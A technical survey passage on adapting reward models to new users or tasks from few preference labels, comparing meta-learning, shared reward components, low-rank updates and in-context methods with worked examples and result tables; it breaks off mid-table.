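Pretraining can also fail simply because the loss function changes between stages. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) examines robot reward models trained first on demonstrations, with a squared-error loss, and then on preference labels, with a cross-entropy loss. When the loss changed, the gradient fell almost to zero and the reward model stopped learning. Performance levelled off far below that of a model that kept the demonstration reward and learned a correction to it. If fine-tuning stalls in this way, the two training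 stages may need to be better matched, which meta-learning would not necessarily achieve.

*Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (Lin, Son and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent comparison of MAML and joint training on preference labels, with each language treated as a task. The joint-training baseline uses the same data and code as MAML but sets the inner step size to zero, so the query loss is the loss of the shared weights. Most of the experiments use direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model.

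The table shows results for a Gemma model with 270 million parameters after adaptation to 100 labels in the target language. The source tasks were four Romance languages. Each figure is the percentage of prompts on which a separately trained reward model scored the adapted model's response higher than the original model's.

| Target language | MAML | Joint training | Target labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
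| French | 66.9 | 66.3 | 53.8 |
| Catalan | 70.6 | 69.8 | 63.5 |
| Romanian | 79.8 | 59.5 | 51.6 |
| Slovak | 79.7 | 70.0 | 64.0 |
| Arabic | 75.4 | 61.1 | 53.7 |
| Indonesian | 76.9 | 63.6 | 49.0 |
| Malayalam | 65.0 | 57.3 | 54.0 |
| Kannada | 78.4 | 57.4 | 59.3 |

For French and Catalan, joint training does almost as well as MAML. For the five languages outside the Romance family, MAML leads by 8 to 21 points. Lin and colleagues suggest that joint training depends on features the languages share, and that these features transfer less well to more distantly related languages. Romanian doesn't fit this explanation, because MAML leads by 20 points even though all the source languages are close relatives of Romanian.

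MAML's advantage was smaller in a larger model, BLOOM (7.1 billion parameters). With 100 labels in French, Catalan or Romanian, MAML led joint training by between 1 and 5 points. It still led with 8,000 labels, but with 40,000 the jointly trained model was ahead by 2 to 3 points in all three languages. The researchers had expected the benefit of meta-training to fade once the target labels outnumbered the source labels. That would explain why MAML's lead shrank, but not why joint training, which used the same source data, overtook it. With the small Gemma model, MAML was still 4 to 10 points ahead at 40,000 labels.

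The evidence for reward models themselves is more limited. Lin and colleagues also meta-trained reward models and used them to train policies. With 100 labels, these policies had higher win rates than the baselines in every target language. With 8,000 or more labels, they beat policies trained on target labels alone but were only "competitive" with joint training. The researchers had also applied MAML to the fine-tuning stage that precedes reward modelling, so the win rates do not isolate the reward model's contribution. No human judged the responses in any of these experiments.

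Their theoretical analysis shows that MAML adapts faster than joint training if the inner step size is small enough and the shift from the joint start to the MAML start points towards the plain average of the tasks' optima. The one-weight example meets the condition on direction, since the average is 0.5 and MAML moves the start down from 0.8. The proof covers simple log-linear policies, so for deep networks it is only a guide to when MAML might help.

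The pattern at small sample sizes also appears outside reward modelling. *Robust Neural Stimulation Response Modeling Through Meta-Learning and Pretraining* (2026) compares MAML with a simpler form of pretraining for predicting responses to neural stimulation. With a calibration set of 1,000, MAML's predictions explained 39.7% of the variance and the simpler method's explained 34.5%. MAML was ahead at every calibration set size. Together, these comparisons favour MAML when the source tasks conflict or target labels are very scarce. With thousands of labels and closely related tasks, joint pretraining is competitive with MAML and avoids the extra computation of the inner loop.

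It is also unclear how much of MAML's success comes from rapid adaptation. According to the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the early layers of a MAML network hardly change while it adapts to a new task, which suggests that meta-training mainly produces features that many tasks can use. Finn and colleagues had themselves noted that adjusting the last layer may be enough if the features are suitable. A reward model could then keep its features fixed and adapt only the few weights that combine them. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a MAML-style procedure to find a starting point for such weights.

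## Shared reward components with individual weights

A reward model that keeps its features fixed and adapts only the weights on them is a weighted sum. For a prompt x and a response y, the reward for person i is

r_i(x, y) = w_i1 φ_1(x, y) + w_i2 φ_2(x, y) + … + w_iK φ_K(x, y)

Everyone shares the reward components φ_1 to φ_K, which a developer learns from many people's labels. The K weights are specific to person i, so the developer only has to estimate these weights from a new person's labels. For a robot, i stands for a task, and the components score states and actions. Reward models with hand-picked features have the same form, but here each component can be a neural network, so the weighted sum can express a much wider range of reward functions.

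Suppose one component rewards brevity and another rewards warmth. A user with weights (1, 0.2) mainly wants short answers, while a user with weights (−0.5, 1) likes friendly answers and doesn't mind if they are long. Training doesn't favour these two components over others that produce exactly the same scores, such as their sum and difference with weights (w_1 + w_2)/2 and (w_1 − w_2)/2. A developer therefore can't assume that a learned component matches a recognisable quality such as brevity.

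### What one label does to two weights

If d_k is component k's score for response A minus its score for response B, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(w_1 d_1 + … + w_K d_K))]

With the components fixed, fitting the weights is logistic regression, a standard statistical method whose loss has no local minima to trap the training.

Take a user with starting weights (0.5, 0.5) and a comparison with differences (−1, 0.5). Response A scores 1 point lower than B on the first component and half a point higher on the second. The gap in total score is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25, so the model predicts a 0.44 probability that the user will choose A. The user does choose A. With a step size of 1, one gradient step changes the weights by

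1 × (1 − 0.44) × (−1, 0.5) = (−0.56, 0.28)

The new weights are (−0.06, 0.78), the gap is now 0.45, and the predicted probability of choosing A is 0.61.

The same label changes the predictions for some pairs the user has never seen. For a pair with differences (−2, 0), the probability of choosing A rises from 0.27 to 0.53. But for a pair with differences (0.5, 1), the gap is 0.75 both before and after the step. The first comparison gave no information about the direction in which this pair differs, so the user would have to answer another comparison.

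With two components, a person's ranking of responses depends only on the direction of their weight vector, which is an angle between 0 and 360 degrees. One correctly answered comparison rules out half the circle, and if each later comparison halves the remaining range, seven answers narrow the angle to a range of less than 3 degrees. Real people would need more than seven comparisons. A linear reward model on 4,000 features has 4,000 weights, so seven labels leave at least 3,993 independent directions without any evidence.

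### What the theory proves and assumes

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, calculate how much a group of people can gain from sharing components. They consider N parties, each a person or a group, with n labelled comparisons per party. A pretrained model describes every response by d numbers, and the K components are unknown linear combinations of those numbers. The researchers fit the components and all the weights together, choosing the values that make the observed labels most probable. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the squared error of every party's estimated reward is then at most a constant times

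[K² + d K² ln(d)/N + ln(N/δ)] / n

For a reward model fitted to one party alone, the corresponding bound is proportional to d/n. If d = 1,000, K = 2 and δ = 0.05, the expression in square brackets is about 42 with 1,000 parties, compared with 1,000 for separate models. With 10 parties it is about 2,770, so the bound gives no reason to expect a benefit. The constants are unknown and the figures are rough, but they show that learning the components requires a lot of data, so many parties must contribute for sharing to help.

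These researchers want a single policy for everyone, so they keep the parties' rewards separate only until they choose that policy. In their example, half the population prefers A to B to C and the other half has the reverse order. Pooling the labels makes the three options indistinguishable. If the two rewards are kept separate, maximising their product selects B, the compromise.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, prove similar results for personal policies, including for a person absent from the source data. Their algorithm freezes the components and fits only the new person's weights. It then selects the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function still consistent with the labels. Errors in the components and in the weights can both make this policy worse than the best one. Component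 errors shrink as the source labels accumulate, but the new person's labels cannot correct them because the components are frozen. Weight errors contribute a shortfall of roughly √(K/n), so four times as many labels halve it. They also prove that, for people in the source data, no method can improve on √(K/n) in the worst case.

The proofs assume that each person's true reward is a weighted sum of components that the model can learn. They also assume that the people in the source data differ enough in their weights. If everyone values brevity and warmth in the same proportion, the model can learn only that combination from their labels, which doesn't cover a new user who likes brevity but not warmth. Zhong and colleagues point out that some pairs of parties can agree, as long as the parties together vary in all K directions. Finally, the labelled comparisons must cover the kinds of response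 that the new policy will give.

The theorems also require many labels per person. Zhong and colleagues require n to be much larger than d, so each party in the example would have to label well over 1,000 comparisons. Park and colleagues require enough comparisons for the sample to reflect the true spread of the features, and for linear components that number also grows roughly in proportion to d. The theorems therefore give little assurance about data sets in which thousands of people each provide a handful of labels.

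In a simulation by Zhong and colleagues, 24 parties had rewards built from three shared components of 24 features. The minimum number of labels per party ranged from 150 to 3,000 across sample sizes. Fitting the parties' rewards jointly led to better policies than fitting them separately at every sample size, though separate fitting improved with more labels. Pooling everyone's labels left a substantial gap even with the most data. Because the researchers generated the rewards from three components, the simulation did not test the main assumption that parties share a few components.

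Sharing may matter most for small groups. The earlier method MaxMin-RLHF learns a separate reward model for each group and trains the policy to help the group with the lowest reward. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) report in *SharedRep-RLHF* that MaxMin-RLHF performs poorly when that group is a minority. Their method instead learns traits that the groups' labels have in common, and it raised the win rate by up to 20% in their language experiments. The result fits the theory, since a minority's separate model has few labels to learn from.

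### Revised components, prototypes and factors

The idea predates chat assistants: Mendez, Shivkumar and Eaton (2018), in *Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to agents that learn a series of tasks from demonstrations and revise the shared components as each task arrives. If the tenth task rewards something that the first nine ignored, a revised component can capture it, but frozen components cannot. The drawback is that revising a shared component also changes the reward for earlier tasks that use it.

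*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) builds on the ideal point model from psychology, in which each person has an ideal response in mind and usually prefers whichever of two responses is closer to it. PAL learns K prototypes, which are typical ideal points, and a space in which distances reflect people's judgements. Each person's ideal is a weighted average of the prototypes. Training begins with random prototypes and weights and adjusts them together with the space. For a new person, PAL learns only the weights. Until that person has labelled anything, it can use the training users' average weights.

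One version of PAL makes each prototype a function of the prompt and scores a response by its similarity to the person's ideal point. This is the component model, with φ_k as the similarity to prototype k. PAL's weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so a new person's ideal point always lies between the prototypes. If the prototypes correspond to a short answer and a medium one, no weights can describe someone who wants a long answer.

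PAL's advantage depends on how much the people in the data disagree. Chen and colleagues took real choices between generated images and added colour filters to create two groups of users with opposite tastes. In one version of these data, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices correctly, compared with 75.4% for a single reward model. On real comparisons of Reddit summaries, the number of prototypes made almost no difference. For users in the training data, accuracy was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten.

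The researchers attribute this to how such data sets are made. The people who labelled the summaries followed a strict rubric, and the project kept only labellers who agreed sufficiently with its own researchers. In the image data set, different users gave the same answer for 94% of the pairs that more than one of them had labelled. Such data contain little disagreement to model, and the extra weights used to model it can be harmful. In the PAL simulations, learning diverse preferences sometimes reduced accuracy when each user had supplied too few labels. New users also needed more comparisons as the number of prototypes grew.

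LoRe (Bose and colleagues, 2025) and PReF (Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) write the reward directly as a weighted sum of shared components. Cai and colleagues, who build on both methods, describe LoRe as learning a set of basis reward functions and fitting each user's weights separately. LoRe's name refers to low-rank reward modelling and the PReF paper's title refers to reward factorisation, terms that come from matrix algebra. If K components are enough, a table of scores with a row for every person and a column for every response is the product of two much smaller tables, one holding the people's weights and the other holding the responses' component scores. With 1,000 people, 10,000 responses and two components, 22,000 numbers determine all 10 million scores.

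### Low-rank updates for robots

"Low-rank" has a different meaning in Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025), in *FLoRA*. Their method adapts a robot that already performs a task to a person's preferred style, such as closing a drawer from the right. It has no set of components that many people share. It freezes the robot's reward model and adds a small correction to the network's weights. If W is the weight matrix of a layer, the adapted matrix is

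W + BA

where B and A are two thin matrices that the new labels train. B starts at zero, so the adapted reward is identical to the original before training. A layer in their experiments that connects 256 units to another 256 has 65,536 weights. At the rank of 16 that the researchers used, B and A have 8,192 entries for such a layer. This is far more than the two or three weights that a component model needs for each person, but the correction can also express wishes that no earlier person had.

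The correction is small because a full update can destroy the original reward. Marta and colleagues took a reward model for closing a drawer and fine-tuned all its parameters on 200 synthetic labels that favoured closing from the right. The new model gave high rewards only in a narrow region of states and actions, and a robot trained on it might push the table instead of the drawer. They call this catastrophic reward forgetting. The labels are based on style and contain little information about the drawer itself, so fine-tuning can overwrite what the model had learned about the task.

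FLoRA often needed fewer than 100 labels. Marta and colleagues report that its combined reward for task and style was on average 19% higher than the alternatives, which included full fine-tuning. They also applied it to a real robot arm and to a four-legged robot that learned to follow a person on one side. Programs supplied the labels, with deliberate errors in about 10% of the simulated cases. The researchers saw no difference in the real-world tasks when they gave the labels themselves, but they knew which style they wanted to teach, and an ordinary user might be less consistent.

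### Meta Reward Modeling

The component model still needs starting weights for each new person, and these strongly affect the result when there are few labels. Meta Reward Modeling (Cai et al., 2026) chooses them with a procedure similar to MAML. Skywork-Reward, a pretrained reward model, converts each response into an embedding (a list of numbers), which two small trainable components then score.

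Each round of training uses two users as its tasks, with 10% of each user's training labels in the support set and 90% in the query set. The inner update is a single gradient step that changes only the user's weights. The outer update changes the shared starting weights and the components, and gives more importance to the user with the higher query loss. After training, a new user's labels change only that user's two weights, which the system stores.

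The extra importance is meant to protect users whom an average would neglect. Cai and colleagues multiply each user's query loss L by

1 / [1 + exp(−(L − τ)/γ)]

where τ is a threshold and γ controls how sharply the multiplier changes around it. In the main experiments, τ separates the harder half of the users from the easier half, and γ is 0.5. If two users have losses of 0.5 and 0.9 and the threshold is 0.7, their multipliers are 0.40 and 0.60. The easier user still counts. In a version that concentrated on the hardest tenth of users, overall accuracy fell and the worst-served users did not benefit.

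Cai and colleagues tested the method on two data sets. They used 1,287 participants from PRISM, a data set of conversations with language models, with about six dialogues each. They also used 40 labellers from Reddit TLDR, a data set of summary comparisons, with about 3,750 comparisons each. Half of the people served as training users and half as new users. On Reddit, the researchers limited the training users to 100 or 150 labels and the new users to 50. They repeated every experiment with 20 random splits.

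The table shows the percentage of held-out choices by new users that each method predicted correctly. The shared model is a single reward model trained on everyone's labels, with no personal weights. Apart from SynthesizeMe, the main alternatives that infer a user's preferences from examples are GPO and variational preference learning (VPL).

| Method | PRISM | Reddit, 100 labels per training user | Reddit, 150 labels per training user |
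|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 64.2 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| PAL | 61.4 | 65.9 | 66.7 |
| LoRe | 63.1 | 68.6 | 68.8 |
| GPO | 64.2 | 68.0 | 68.6 |
| VPL | 64.0 | 67.7 | 67.9 |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 64.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| Meta Reward Modeling, older embedding | 64.9 | 69.0 | 69.5 |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer embedding | 65.2 | 69.6 | 69.8 |

Meta Reward Modeling has the highest accuracy in every column, but its lead is small. The fair comparison uses the older embedding, as most of the other methods did. With that embedding, Meta Reward Modeling predicted 64.9% of choices correctly across all PRISM users, both training and new, while the shared model predicted 64.4%. Meta Reward Modeling reached 65.3% only with the newer embedding, and Cai and colleagues mark the improvement over the best baseline as statistically significant only for that version. Part of the gain comes from the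 embedding, because the newer pretrained model was more accurate before any further training (60.3% against 59.5% on PRISM).

PAL and LoRe did worse than the shared model on PRISM, where each person supplied few labels. LoRe did better than the shared model on Reddit, where people supplied more. Splitting a reward into components and weights does not by itself make a few labels sufficient, as the researchers confirmed by removing parts of their method. These are the results for new PRISM users, with the older embedding:

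| Version | All new users | Worst-served tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.9 | 37.9 |
| Without reweighting of hard users | 64.5 | 37.2 |
| One network in place of components | 63.8 | 37.2 |
| Without meta-learning | 63.1 | 36.1 |

Without meta-learning, the version with components and separately trained weights reached 63.1%, the same as LoRe and about a point below the shared model. Meta-learning therefore contributes more to the result than the components do. Accuracy rose only slightly from one component to two and then levelled off. With a single component, a person's weight can only stretch or reverse the ranking of responses, so most of the method's accuracy seems to come from a ranking that nearly everyone shares.

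The 38% accuracy in the last column is weak evidence that the model misunderstands a particular group of people. The researchers picked out these users by their test results, and small test sets produce some poor results by chance. If the model had a true accuracy of 65% for every user, and each user had ten test comparisons, the worst tenth of users would still average about 37%. Testing the same users on new comparisons would show whether their low scores persist. If they do, the model is less accurate for these users than guessing, which would give 50%, and it would train an assistant to do the opposite of what they want.

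Cai and colleagues measured only how well the reward models predict choices and did not train an assistant on them. They warn that a personal reward model may be easier for an assistant to exploit because it is based on so little feedback. They also assume that a person's preferences stay the same.

### Wishes that a weighted sum cannot express

A user may want short answers to casual questions and long answers to medical ones. If the only relevant component measures brevity, a positive weight gives the wrong ranking for medical questions and a negative weight gives the wrong ranking for casual ones. With equal numbers of labels from both kinds of question, the best weight is zero, and the model gives each answer a 50% chance of being chosen.

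The problem here is the component, since a weighted sum can handle context if its components depend on the prompt. A second component could reward brevity after a casual question and length after a medical one, and this user would put all the weight on it. PAL's prompt-dependent prototypes allow for this, as do the components in Meta Reward Modeling. But training will produce such a component only if some source users' preferences changed with the subject. And if the relevant context isn't in the prompt, as when the same user is sometimes in a hurry, no function of the prompt and response can capture it.

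The model is harder to adapt to a user who cares about something no source user cared about. Suppose a blind user's screen reader handles tables badly, but the source users were indifferent to tables. Two answers that differ only in whether they contain a table then get the same score from every component, so all the differences d_k are zero. The predicted probability is therefore 0.5 whatever the weights are. The gradient step is a multiple of (d_1, …, d_K), so it is also zero, and labels on such pairs do not change the weights, however many there are.

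Answers with tables are often longer. If this user keeps rejecting them, the weight on brevity will rise, and the model will favour short answers in general. It may predict the user's early choices quite well and then fail on a long answer without a table. A developer could check for this by holding back some of the user's labels. If accuracy on them stops improving as the user provides more labels, the components may not capture something the user cares about.

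The remedy is to learn a new component or to change the network itself, as FLoRA does. The pretrained embedding may well encode tables even though the trained components don't use that information, so a new component could use it. But the developer would then have to use a single person's labels to find one relevant direction among thousands of features, which is the problem shared components were meant to avoid.

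## Inferring the task or person from examples

Meta Reward Modeling and FLoRA both train some weights for each new person. A developer can instead train a network that takes a few of the person's labelled comparisons as part of its input. The network computes a reward r(x, y, C) for prompt x and response y, where the context C is the set of those comparisons. After training, the weights are fixed and shared by all users, so adapting to a new person only requires changing the context and takes a single pass through the network.

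Training resembles MAML. For each source task or person, the developer puts some labels into the context as a support set and trains the network to predict a query set of other labels. There is no inner gradient step, so the network has to learn how to use the examples to make predictions. For example, if half of the source users like short answers and half like long ones, the network can learn to approximate the Bayesian update from a new user's first choice, even if the training data doesn't identify the two types.

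Cai and colleagues argue that such methods fail when feedback is sparse, because a short context cannot distinguish one user's wishes from another's. But a gradient step on the same few labels has no more information. A weakness more specific to fixed networks is that they may not improve as labels accumulate, because they can only apply the inference procedure they learned from the source users. Retraining the weights on enough labels can produce a reward that no source user had.

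### A code for each person

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, divide the work between two networks. An encoder converts a person's labelled comparisons into a code z, which is a short list of numbers, and a reward model takes z as an extra input. The encoder outputs a bell curve for each number in the code, and the width of the curve expresses how uncertain the number is. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

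average of ln P(label | pair, z) − D(q(z | C), p(z))

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry fit, with z drawn from the encoder's distribution q. In the second term, D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from a standard bell curve p. This term penalizes a precise code, so the encoder narrows the distribution only if that improves the predictions. The developer needs to know which labels came from the same person, but nothing else about that person.

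The size of these rewards can differ greatly from one code to another, because when a user's labels are perfectly consistent, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gaps between scores grow. A policy trained for all users at once would then favour those with the largest rewards. Poddar and colleagues therefore replaced each score with a value between 0 and 1, the average probability that the user would prefer that state to other states in the data.

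In tests of variational preference learning (VPL), simulated robots had to infer, for example, which of five places in a home a user wanted a bowl moved to. A single reward model averaged the users' goals, and the resulting policies satisfied few of them. With VPL, a maze-running agent did about as well as one told the goal.

The researchers built two kinds of synthetic data for language models. In the Pets data, two users rank four kinds of animal. In the UltraFeedback data, each user always prefers the response that scores higher on one attribute, such as helpfulness or honesty. The table shows the percentage of choices predicted correctly. Distributional preference learning, an earlier method, estimates how much the reward varies across users but cannot identify the individual user.

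| Data and language model | One shared model | Distributional preference learning | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, only pairs on which the users disagree (GPT-2) | 63.3 | 70.6 | 100 |
| Pets, all pairs (GPT-2) | 94.9 | 95.0 | 100 |
| UltraFeedback, two users (GPT-2) | 49.8 | 49.6 | 74.8 |
| UltraFeedback, two users (Llama 2, 7B) | 47.2 | 49.5 | 76.4 |
| UltraFeedback, four users (GPT-2) | 53.5 | 52.9 | 61.5 |

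VPL's lead of about 25 points with two UltraFeedback users is partly due to the data. Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which all users agreed, so a shared model of two users can only guess. The filter also ensures that each example in the context helps identify the user. With four users, some pairs separate only one user from the other three, and VPL's lead falls to 8 points. When Cai and colleagues tested VPL on the real users of PRISM, it did no better than a shared model.

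VPL tolerates mistakes in the context. It still beat the other methods with 25% of the context labels reversed at test time, and longer contexts helped. With 50% reversed, the labels carry no information, and accuracy fell to that of the shared model.

### Reading survey scores, and adapting the policy itself

*Group Preference Optimization* (GPO), by Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), uses a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. The transformer takes the examples and the new responses together and predicts the new scores directly, without first summarizing the examples in a separate code. Each example combines an embedding of a question and answer with a number for how much the group likes that answer. Zhao and colleagues left out the usual position markers so that the order of the examples makes no difference.

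The main experiments with GPO used opinion surveys from 22 demographic groups in the United States and from 14 countries. Each answer's score was the share of the group that chose it. One example therefore contains much more information than a preference label, because it summarises many people's choices. Given 15 or 20 examples, GPO predicted distributions of answers that were closer to the true ones than the best alternative's, by an average of 7.1% for the American groups and 8.4% for the countries. GPO can also use pairwise comparisons, but these results do not show how well it would do with them.

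The poor results of the alternatives show why the network needs training on other groups. When Zhao and colleagues put the same examples into an ordinary language model's prompt, its predictions for the American groups were worse than with no examples. A separate reward model for each group did worse than fine-tuning the language model on that group, perhaps because the reward model overfitted the 15 or 20 examples.

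GPO also adapted to individuals. The researchers took 100 participants from each of 15 surveys and used 12 of each person's 30 answers as context. GPO predicted the remaining answers better than the other methods across the 15 topics. Adapting to individuals is closer to what an assistant does with a new user, although picking an option in a survey is simpler than comparing two long responses.

VPL and GPO both produce scores, which a developer can use to train or steer a policy. Few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO), which Singh and colleagues introduced in 2025, adapts the language model itself. It combines meta-learning with direct preference optimisation, which treats a language model as an implicit reward model:

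r(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, π_ref is the same probability before this training, and β is a constant. If the model's input also includes the user's labelled comparisons, π and the implicit reward both depend on the user. This may be why *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) describes FSPO as fitting personal reward models, while Cai and colleagues describe it as learning preferences at the level of the policy. A new user needs no further round of reinforcement learning, but the developer has no separate score for checking or ranking another model's responses.

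### Ten questions, some with wrong answers

ANOLE, a robot system by Ren and colleagues, chooses a task code without an encoder. It predicts the person's ten answers under each candidate code and selects the code with the fewest wrong predictions.

The simplest way to choose questions is binary search, in which each question is about a pair that divides the remaining candidates in half, and every candidate inconsistent with the person's answer is discarded. A single mistaken answer therefore eliminates the true goal. Ren and colleagues instead treated the problem as a version of the Rényi-Ulam game, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions, some of which may be answered falsely.

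Suppose that the system allows for two wrong answers in ten. It gives each candidate a weight, which is the number of ways the remaining answers could turn out without the candidate exceeding two wrong predictions in total. With r questions left and e wrong predictions so far, the weight is

C(r, 0) + C(r, 1) + … + C(r, 2 − e)

where C(r, j) is the number of ways to choose j questions out of r. Before the first question, every candidate has a weight of 1 + 10 + 45 = 56. Afterwards, a candidate that predicted the answer correctly has a weight of 1 + 9 + 36 = 46, and one that did not has a weight of 1 + 9 = 10. A wrong prediction makes a candidate less likely to win but doesn't remove it. The sum of all the weights is Berlekamp's volume, named after the information theorist Elwyn Berlekamp. For each question, the system samples 100 pairs of clips and picks the one that guarantees the largest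 reduction in the volume, whichever way the person answers.

With this tolerance, ten questions can single out one candidate from only about 18 (1,024 / 56), even if every question halves the volume. If the answers contained no mistakes, ten questions could single out one from 1,024. For a robot that may have to run in any direction, 18 evenly spaced candidates would be 20 degrees apart.

The researchers tested the system on six benchmarks with simulated robots, giving each answer a 20% chance of being wrong. At that rate, more than two of the ten answers are wrong about 32% of the time. The system still did clearly better than versions of it that used binary search or random questions. When all the answers were correct, binary search did just as well.

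Ren and colleagues also tested a learned encoder, which converted the person's answers into a task code much as VPL does. It did worse than counting wrong predictions, even when the counting method used random questions. The encoder still did worse after they added mistakes to its training data. VPL's encoder worked well on other simulated tasks, but Poddar and colleagues did not compare it with ANOLE, so it is unclear whether the earlier failure came from that particular encoder or from encoders in general.

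Error tolerance matters less if people make mistakes mainly on close comparisons. When the simulated teacher's mistakes followed the Bradley-Terry formula, the pairs were usually easy enough that it hardly ever made any, and ANOLE, binary search and random questions performed about equally well. ANOLE is therefore most useful for handling mistakes unrelated to difficulty, such as pressing the wrong key.

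A human participant also answered ten questions in each of 20 runs on three of the benchmarks, and 6.2% of the answers were wrong. At that rate, a run of ten answers would contain more than two mistakes only about 2% of the time. The participant saw each clip as a path on a flat map, with an arrow showing the assigned direction. The experiment therefore tested whether a person can communicate an assigned goal in ten answers, which is easier than judging clips by one's own preferences.

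ANOLE normally needs the true rewards of its source tasks, which a developer may not have. One variant instead trained its policy on rewards learned from preferences on those tasks, and it still did significantly better than the encoder versions.

### What a linear decoder cannot do

Sun and colleagues asked whether a transformer that takes only preference labels can adapt correctly to any new person. They analysed a transformer with a single layer of linear attention, which, unlike an ordinary transformer, combines its examples using only addition and multiplication. As in the component model, each person has their own weights w, but here the features are known in advance. The true gap in reward between two responses is the weighted sum w · d, where d lists the differences between their features.

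The transformer first averages the n examples in its context into a summary:

s = (1/n) × (c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₙdₙ)

where c is +1 if the person chose the first response and −1 if they chose the second. For a new pair with differences d, it predicts a reward gap of s · Ud. The matrix U is the only thing that training changes, and it is the same for everyone. Sun and colleagues prove that this training has a single best solution, so a failure would not be the result of poor optimisation.

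As the number of examples grows, s approaches the average of tanh(w · d / 2) × d over all pairs. When the reward gap is g, tanh(g/2) is the probability of choosing the first response minus the probability of choosing the second. It rises steeply near zero and flattens out towards 1, so s is a nonlinear function of w. To predict correctly for everyone, the matrix U would have to recover w from s, which a linear map cannot do in general.

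The proof uses a case with one feature, in which d is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The summary is then s = tanh(w/2), and a correct prediction requires U = w / tanh(w/2), which varies with the strength of a person's preference. Sun and colleagues choose a population in which s is spread evenly between −1 and 1. Training then gives a U of about 2.6. (One step of the published proof halves s, which would give 5.2, but the conclusion is the same.) The table shows what the trained model predicts for four people when d is +1.

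| Person's weight w | U needed | True chance of choosing the first response | Predicted chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.16 | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 2.63 | 88.1% | 87.9% |
| 4 | 4.15 | 98.2% | 92.5% |
| 6 | 6.03 | 99.8% | 93.0% |

The model is slightly too confident about people with weak preferences, and it cannot predict a probability above about 93%. All four people belong to the training population, so this failure is not limited to unfamiliar people. The model correctly predicts the more likely choice for everyone in the example, but its probabilities are wrong.

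Sun and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion, that adapting to unseen people from comparisons alone is "fundamentally impossible, even with expressive transformer architectures and unlimited data". They also argue that labels reveal only which response a person prefers, not how strongly. This is wrong under the Bradley-Terry model, which they assume throughout, because people choose the response they prefer more consistently when the preference is stronger.

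The same holds with many features. With unlimited examples, the summary s is the gradient of the function

G(w) = average of 2 ln cosh(w · d / 2)

If the differences d span the whole feature space, as Sun and colleagues assume in their first theorem, G is strictly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction. A strictly convex function never has the same gradient at two points, so two people with different weights always produce different summaries. In the one-feature example, the formula w = 2 artanh(s) gives the weight, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. With more features, logistic regression recovers the weights. Sun and colleagues cite work showing that transformers can carry out gradient descent on the examples in their context, which is one way to fit a logistic regression.

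The theorem therefore shows only that one fixed linear decoder is not enough. The labels may still contain the information, and a larger transformer may be able to extract it. With few labels, though, the flattening of the curve is a serious practical problem. People with weights of 4 and 6 differ in their average choice by only 0.03, so a developer would need many answers to tell them apart.

### Adding response times

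Sun and colleagues propose recording how long people take to choose, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence for one response or the other builds up until it reaches a threshold. The evidence starts at 0 and moves at an average speed equal to the reward gap g, with random fluctuations. The person chooses the first response when it reaches +½ and the second when it reaches −½. This gives the same choice probabilities as the Bradley-Terry formula, and the average response time is tanh(g/2) / 2g. Since the average choice is tanh(g/2),

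g = average choice / (2 × average time)

The identity can also be derived by averaging the evidence at the moment of decision. The random fluctuations average out to zero, so this average equals the speed g times the average time. In each decision, the evidence ends at either +½ or −½, which is half of c, so half the average choice equals g times the average time.

Dividing c by the response time in the transformer's summary removes the curve. With enough data, the summary then approaches 2Σw, where the matrix Σ depends only on the features of the pairs. One linear decoder, the inverse of Σ, therefore works for everyone, including people unlike any in the training population. The pairs shown to the new person must still come from the same distribution as the training pairs, because otherwise Σ changes.

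A synthetic experiment drew the training population from two clusters of people and the unfamiliar people from a third. It tested the linear model and GPT-2, an ordinary transformer with 124 million parameters. The table shows the proportion of choices predicted correctly.

| People tested | Input | Linear attention | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the training population | Labels only | 0.936 | 0.925 |
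| Unfamiliar | Labels only | 0.783 | 0.694 |
| From the training population | Labels and response times | 0.878 | 0.905 |
| Unfamiliar | Labels and response times | 0.891 | 0.875 |

Response times greatly improved predictions for unfamiliar people but somewhat reduced accuracy for the training population. Sun and colleagues' theorem applies only to linear decoders, so it does not cover GPT-2, although they take the drop in the second row as confirmation of it. GPT-2 also did worse than the linear model on unfamiliar people. The drop more likely occurred because GPT-2 learned an inference procedure suited to the two training clusters. Training on a wider variety of people might have reduced the drop without response times.

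The identity also involves averages, which require more than one answer, so Sun and colleagues assume that several people with exactly the same weights answer each question. But with that many answers, a developer could estimate the reward gap from the labels alone, as the natural logarithm of the ratio of people who chose the first response to people who chose the second. If 73% chose the first, the estimated gap is about 1. This estimate would also give the linear decoder a signal without the curve, but the researchers did not test it as a baseline. Response times would still help when a small group is unanimous, because the logarithm is then infinite but the times remain informative.

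They also tested GPT-2 on real food choices from 42 participants, who each answered between 60 and 200 questions. Each question offered two options, each containing two foods, one of which the participant would receive at random. The researchers grouped a few participants as a new type of person and trained on the rest.

| Examples in the context | New type, labels only | New type, with response times | Training population, labels only | Training population, with response times |
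|---|---|---|---|---|
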